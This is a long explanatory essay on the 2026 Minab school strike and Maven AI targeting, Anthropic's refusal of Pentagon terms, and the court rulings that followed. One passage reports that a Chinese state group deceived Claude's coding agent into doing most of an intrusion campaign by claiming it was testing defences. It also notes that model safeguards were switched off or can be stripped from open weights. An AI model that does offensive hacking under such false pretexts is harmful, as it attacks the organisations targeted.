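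The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. According to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, walls separated the school from the compound by 2017, and a commercial satellite image from 2018 showed a football pitch and play markings. American analysts noticed changes in 2019, but they logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

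Officers at Central Command then created the target coordinates from outdated data, people briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times (2026). A post on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog explains that officers are expected to check old target data against imagery from another agency. They seem to have skipped that check or done it badly. NDTV cites a later report that they relied on a seven-year-old satellite picture that did not show the school.

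The officials also blamed too much reliance on AI. Some staff expected Maven to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. Palantir said it was not responsible for the data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had failed. If the officials are right, staff erred more by taking the absence of a warning as reassurance than by following a bad recommendation. The West Point experiment could not measure that kind of mistake.

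Three unnamed sources gave CNN a different account. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) summarises their claim that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, but officials ignored them for "expediency". Both accounts could be true of different staff, but the remedies would differ, because training people to distrust software would not have helped those who were already ignoring its correct warnings.

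No public evidence shows that Claude or any other AI chose the school. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* again relies on unnamed sources for the conclusion in its title. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot like Claude apparently played no decisive part in selecting the target. Armies can hit the wrong building without language models. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, points to earlier American strikes in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in 2021.

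Software can still contribute to mistaken strikes by making the target list longer. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, also citing Bloomberg, reports that Maven helped staff do in minutes much of the target-list work that had once taken hours. If one target in 500 is wrong, a force that strikes 100 targets a day makes a mistake every five days on average, while one that strikes 1,000 makes two a day, even if its officers are just as careful.

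### Fewer people to object

The Pentagon had staff whose job was to catch this kind of error. They map where civilians live and work, and suggest less dangerous ways to carry out a strike. According to the officials cited by Zee News, none of them reviewed the Minab site.

Few civilian-protection staff were left to do this work. According to an unreleased Pentagon report cited in The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), the department's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. Cooper has said that Central Command's own team fell from ten to one. The Daily Beast, citing Politico, reports that the centre had 200 staff before a 90% cut, but that figure may include staff elsewhere in the department. In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general described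 the civilian-protection effort as largely "inactive".

More staff might not have saved the school. One defence official told The Intercept that Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined even a fully staffed centre. Wes Bryant, who led its civilian harm assessments until the department forced him out, said the centre had "little to no influence" on operations.

The department also abandoned a database for tracking civilian harm. In May, Cooper told Congress that he knew of one active civilian casualty investigation after the use of 13,629 munitions, while Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents in Iran. Officers who approve targets therefore rarely learn which of their approvals were mistakes, which makes it hard for them to improve their judgment.

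### Whether software can do some of the checking

Defenders of military AI can argue that tired people with eight disconnected systems were never good reviewers. Drew Cukor, the retired colonel who founded Project Maven, said analysts used to spend about 3% of their time on analysis and the rest on collecting data. CSIS writes that Maven speeds up decisions without any loss of rigour, but its figures cover speed and staffing. Analysts gain time to think only if commanders don't use the saved hours to strike more targets.

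In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, didn't believe it.

Newer tools look promising too. After the Minab strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for anything that should disqualify it. One unnamed person told Bloomberg that it had already found some anomalies. The civilian-protection centre developed an AI assistant that cut the time for a civilian assessment by 97% in an Army exercise. Neither claim includes an error rate. In the Vals AI test, though, OpenAI's models never marked the Iranian school as a target, which suggests that some models could have flagged the old entry if given a recent picture.

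Human review catches more of the software's errors only if the reviewer doesn't make the same ones. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cites 2024 Pentagon data that put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at about 60% overall and under 30% in bad conditions, compared with 84% for human analysts. The vision models may have improved considerably since then. Suppose that 40 of 100 detections are wrong, and that an analyst who examines each one independently catches 84% of the errors. About six errors would get through, compared with all 40 if the analyst accepted every detection.

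### What the approver needs

Even with 48 minutes, a reviewer who had only the old database entry and the old photograph would probably have approved the school as a target. With a recent image, the reviewer might have noticed the football pitch in seconds. Time matters because it lets a reviewer look for information that isn't already on the screen. A sensible rule would therefore set a minimum review time for each kind of target, longer for a building in a town than for a launcher in the open, and would cap the day's list at what the available reviewers could handle.

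The reviewer also needs information that doesn't come from the same source as the proposal. A second model that reads the same outdated database will repeat the mistake. Maven could show the officer a recent image marked with its date, and ask what the officer sees before showing its own label. The officer would then judge first and treat the label as something closer to advice, an order in which the cadets did fairly well. This would be slower, so the Pentagon might reserve it for places where civilians are likely to be.

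None of this works in the seconds before a swarm of drones reaches a ship. When people can only interrupt a system, the useful decision is the commander's choice of where to switch it on, for how long and against what kind of object.

An approver must also be able to refuse a strike and have that refusal hold. Refusing is hardest when the president wants an overwhelming assault by Saturday and the officer's own commander is waiting for the list. A reviewer from outside the unit would help, under a rule that an objection stops the strike unless a more senior officer overrules it in writing. The civilian-protection staff could have filled that role, but what happened to them gives other reviewers little reason to expect the Pentagon would back them.

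The Pentagon could test whether human approval works. Airports insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to check whether screeners are paying attention. Similarly, an exercise could put a few known schools and clinics on a target list and measure what share officers reject when they must decide as quickly as they would in wartime. That share would be better evidence than any promise that humans make the final decision. No such figure is public for Maven, nor is the number of proposed targets that officers rejected in Iran.

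## What happened when a supplier refused

No outsider can make the Pentagon run such an exercise, but a supplier doesn't need permission to refuse to sell. Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 is the fullest test so far of whether a limit set by one company changes anything once the customer objects.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later set out the undisputed facts. On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei and his colleagues that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that their concerns were understandable. He gave them until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If they didn't, he would either designate Anthropic a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The two threats were hard to reconcile because they treated the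 company as both a danger to national security and an essential supplier.

### The president's order and the two designations

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on his social media platform for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though agencies that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, got six months to phase it out. He threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't help.

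A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted his own order on X. He told his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred any company that did business with the military from conducting "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have stopped even a caterer at a naval base from using Claude. The government later conceded that no statute allowed the ban.

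Civilian agencies obeyed quickly. The personnel office blocked Claude at once, the Treasury announced that it was ending all use of Claude, and Homeland Security's leaders ordered firewall blocks. One of Anthropic's partners replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic how the measures would affect them. The company estimated that all the measures together would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

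The legal paperwork came afterwards. Emil Michael's four-page risk memorandum is dated 2 March, Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received two letters on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Each letter relied on a different statute. The first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, dates from 2010 and lets the defence secretary keep a supplier out of national security systems if "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, dates from 2018 and gives a similar power to the heads of federal agencies. It covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage a product, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it. Challenges under the 2018 law go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March.

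### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She first found that the government had punished the company for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the measures. The government could still have won by proving that it would have done the same to a company that refused without making public statements.

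In the government's own documents, Hegseth had complained of Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. Officials announced the measures the day after Amodei published his refusal. By then the Pentagon had worked under Anthropic's restrictions for about two years. During that time, the Pentagon's security agency gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. According to Lin's order, nobody at the department had recorded a supply chain concern before the dispute.

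Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by acting on the accusations before the company could answer them. Michael's main fear was that Anthropic could interfere with a running model. Given the chance, Anthropic could have explained that it had no access.

Her third group of findings concerned administrative law. She read the 2010 statute as a defence against hidden sabotage, not against a supplier openly insisting on contract terms. Pentagon rules also require the risk assessment to come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was then negotiating the contract. He finished it one business day after Hegseth publicly announced the result. Lin concluded that the official reasons were a pretext.

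Anthropic lost one claim, that the president had no power at all to order agencies to drop a company. Lin found that Anthropic hadn't shown this. A future president who gave a lawful reason and didn't insult the company might therefore fare better.

The government's lawyers wrote that the Pentagon feared hidden changes to Claude "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". Lin took this as an admission that Anthropic could not have escaped the measures by signing on 27 February. If she is right, accepting "all lawful uses" doesn't fully protect a supplier that officials distrust.

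### The appeals court's ruling

From the start, the D.C. Circuit was more cautious about interfering. On 8 April it refused to suspend the second designation while the case went on; The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the danger of courts managing the military's technology during a war.

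On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon, according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The ruling depends heavily on the words "otherwise manipulate" in the 2018 law. The majority took them to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to Anthropic's petition as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. A supplier can do all of those things without any hostile purpose.

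Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to decline certain tasks. The judges reasoned that it could therefore train a future version to decline tasks the Pentagon considers authorised and necessary, and that the Pentagon reasonably feared it would. They had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", but wrote that the law turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*). According to Constantin, she read the statute narrowly and pointed to its history, which concerns hostile states rather than a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

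Both readings have some support. Courts often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list by the items before it, and sabotage and data theft are things that enemies do, which favours Henderson's reading. But Congress wrote "maliciously" next to only one item in the list, and it chose "any person" where the older statute has "an adversary". These choices suggest it wanted the newer law to apply more broadly.

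However, the majority's reading may apply to every frontier developer, since each one trains its models to refuse some requests and so "manipulates" its product in this sense. OpenAI, for example, runs filters that can block a soldier's request. It could answer that the Pentagon agreed to those filters, whereas Katsas was worried about a supplier blocking work that the contract allows. But Katsas referred to functions that the department "deems" authorised, which lets the department decide what its own contract allows.

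| | Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| What makes a supplier a risk | Possible covert sabotage by an adversary | Ability to control how the product behaves, whatever the motive |
| Steps the Pentagon skipped | Serious, because Hegseth might have changed his mind | Harmless, because he would have decided the same way |
| Retaliation for speech | Proved | Rejected |
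| Result | Blocks that designation, Trump's order and the ban on commercial dealings | Lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its systems and its contractors' work for it |

In the third row, both courts thought Hegseth had already made up his mind. Lin held that this was no excuse for skipping the procedure. The majority in Washington held that the procedure would have made no difference, which implies that listening first matters less when an official is unlikely to change his mind.

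A recent D.C. Circuit decision makes this harder to defend. In August the court held that the Pentagon should have let Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, respond before listing it as a Chinese military company. Lin quoted the decision, in which the judges would not presume that a chance to respond "would have had no effect". The government can answer that the 2018 law lets an agency delay notice when national security is urgent. It would then have to explain why the danger was too urgent to consult the supplier first but still allowed the government to keep using it for six months.

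### What the courts left open

Both rulings can stand because they concern different statutes. The majority in Washington wrote that it had "no quarrel" with the conclusions in the California case. This seems to refer to Lin's reading of the 2010 law, since the courts disagreed about retaliation. Under the two rulings, the Pentagon can exclude Claude, and defence contractors cannot use it in work for the department. They can still use it for other customers, and civilian agencies can buy it.

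Neither court decided whether the two restrictions were wise. Lin did not rule on whether Claude is fit to control weapons, and under Katsas's view of the law, Anthropic's reasons were irrelevant. Neither court found that a company has a right to keep the military as a customer on its own terms. Lin protected what Anthropic had said about its limits, not the limits themselves. MeriTalk reports that her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by any lawful route. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, points out that the department could have wound the relationship down through ordinary procurement but chose a rarely used statute instead.

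If Hegseth had done nothing more on 27 February than end the contract, Anthropic would probably have had no case, but it would still have lost the Pentagon as a customer. The lawsuits are about how far the government may go beyond ending a contract, and suppliers can't learn from them how to enforce a limit.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", ignored evidence of retaliation and departed from the court's own precedents on due process. Anthropic also warned that American companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government answered on 18 November that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026).

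Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, but the majority's reading seems broad enough to interest the other judges. The full court appears not to have decided by early December. Axios, in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, expected the government to appeal against Lin's ruling in California.

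### Seven months to remove Claude

Hegseth's six-month deadline passed on 27 August, the day of Lin's ruling. On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer had given the department 180 days, or until 1 September. MeriTalk later reported the deadline as 29 September, so officials may have extended it. Michael said in June that the move was about two-thirds complete. On 10 September he told reporters, including Vincent, that it was about 90% complete, that all of the Maven work had moved "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month.

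That is hard to reconcile with the accounts of the BBC's sources, who said Claude was used in the Iran campaign until about the end of September. According to La Nación, one of them added that staff had used Anthropic's tools, including Mythos, throughout the dispute. The Pentagon announced that it would stop using the tools, but only after the BBC had asked.

Michael was well placed to know and spoke on the record, but he had a reason to make the switch look easy. The BBC's sources were mostly anonymous, and some had left government and may have been describing an older arrangement. Both accounts could be partly right if Michael considered Maven switched once it ran other models, even though some users still had access to Claude. Nobody has confirmed that explanation. A Pentagon spokesperson has since told MeriTalk that all use of Claude has ended.

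Lauren Kahn, who co-wrote the West Point experiment on over-trust, told the BBC that the delay shows users can't simply remove a model. An engineer who replaces one has to rewrite the instructions around it, test the new answers and retrain the people who were used to the old model, and in this case the last tenth of the work may well have been the hardest.

Still, seven months is not long to replace software across a military at war. The Pentagon depended on Claude enough to keep using it after officially declaring it a security risk, but this dependence did not make it accept two restrictions. Anthropic had little chance to exploit the dependence because it had promised a smooth transition, the president had threatened it with prosecution, and a sudden withdrawal would have confirmed the government's claims about it.

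The next supplier to refuse will probably have even less influence, because each competitor the Pentagon brings in makes any single refusal easier to ignore. In February Claude was the only frontier model on the classified networks. The Pentagon has since added several others.

### Whether the refusal changed anything

Anthropic's refusal appears to have failed if its purpose was to keep frontier models out of mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Huamani (2026) notes in *Judge* that OpenAI signed its agreement within hours of the president's order. Other companies have since made deals for classified work. Before February, Anthropic's two bans applied, at least on paper, to every frontier model on classified networks, but they now apply to none.

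The loosest contract also tends to set the limit on what officials can do. If OpenAI's clause stops an official from tracing protesters, the official can use Grok instead, provided it does the job nearly as well. A ban that covers one supplier in four is therefore mostly an inconvenience, though it may still do some good, because moving work between models takes effort and a lawyer who notices the ban in one contract may start asking questions about the other.

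The opposite reading is that the refusal worked by making other companies want written limits. This is true of OpenAI, which strengthened its surveillance clause after a backlash that owed much to the contrast with Anthropic. It is doubtful for Google, since there is no public evidence that it asked for its weaker wording because of the dispute. Nothing suggests that it is true of xAI.

A refusal can start a political argument even if it doesn't prevent any forbidden use, and Congress is probably the better example of this. The Senate committee proposed bans on both uses in June, and Bloomberg Law traced the proposals to the dispute. Hegseth's "any lawful use" policy had attracted far less attention when he published it in January. If Anthropic had quietly signed, all four companies would have been working under the same term by March, and legislators would have had less reason to look at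 it.

The measures may also deter other companies from setting limits. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without warning, and 38 employees of AI companies wrote that the measures would chill debate among the people who know the technology best. A cautious supplier might keep its objections private or stay out of defence work. Either choice would leave the military with fewer suppliers willing to tell it what their models can't do.

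Anthropic has fared better since February than the measures first suggested. Lin's injunction protected most of its business, and the government's lawyers cited its revenue growth as evidence that it had suffered no stigma. Officials wanted Mythos for its cyber abilities. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it in April, weeks after President Trump said the government would never deal with the company again. In late September Trump met Amodei twice and praised him afterwards.

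A company without a product like Mythos couldn't count on such a recovery. Anthropic could withstand losing the Pentagon as a customer because it had many others and a product that the rest of the government badly wanted. A small firm that sells mainly to the military would risk its existence by refusing.

The leading developers could make a limit effective by refusing together. But an agreement among competitors not to serve a customer could break antitrust law, and the Pentagon would have good reason to call it a private veto. The agreement would also last only until one developer needed the money. Getting Congress to pass a ban that binds every supplier is much easier than getting the developers to maintain one themselves.

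### Competition with China

Defenders of the Pentagon also argue that if American developers can refuse and Chinese ones can't, every American limit gives China an advantage. A 2017 Chinese law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work, so China's army doesn't have to worry that a developer will turn it down.

The two countries dominate the field. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts their share of the computing power behind frontier models at about 90%. American companies still lead, at least in cyber work. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to get through. Kimi K3 finished once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models finished six or seven times in ten. On a separate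 set of 41 software flaws, the best American models took full control in about 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results show what a government could get from those models, rather than what ordinary customers get.

Anthropic's restrictions barely threatened this lead. The company offered Claude for cyber operations, planning and foreign intelligence, the uses that matter most against China. Mass surveillance of Americans would not help defeat a Chinese fleet. The restriction on autonomous weapons could matter more, because an army that insists on human approval could lose to one that doesn't, but Anthropic says today's models don't choose targets well enough to help.

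Critics can add that the government harmed the American side more than the supplier did. The designation took a leading model away from the military during a war, and the former national security officials who backed Anthropic warned about losing useful technology. Defenders can correctly reply that the Pentagon soon had other good models, but that also means Anthropic's refusal can't have helped China much.

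Allies of the United States have learned that Washington can cause them to lose access to AI models they depend on. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models, apparently because of their cyber abilities. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. The Pentagon had accused Anthropic of being the kind of supplier that might cut off a customer without notice, but in this case the US government's own order forced the cut-off.

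A European developer that wanted to refuse a military use would also have to rely on its contract. Constantin points out that the European Union's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for defence, so the developer would have no regulator to appeal to.

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its Claude coding agent against about thirty companies and government bodies, and attributed the group with high confidence to the Chinese state. The operators falsely told the agent that it was testing defences, and it then did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The episode supports the case for racing, because it shows that a rival will use any tool that works. It also supports supplier controls, because Anthropic caught the operation by monitoring its own servers.

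Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could eventually matter more than any of these disputes. A developer can't withdraw weights it has published, and a government that has them can remove the model's refusals without the developer's consent. Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights, and the testers found that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. A supplier's refusal constrains a customer only while the supplier's model is clearly better than those the customer can download, and Woodward and Rogoyski judge that the gap in cyber work is narrowing.
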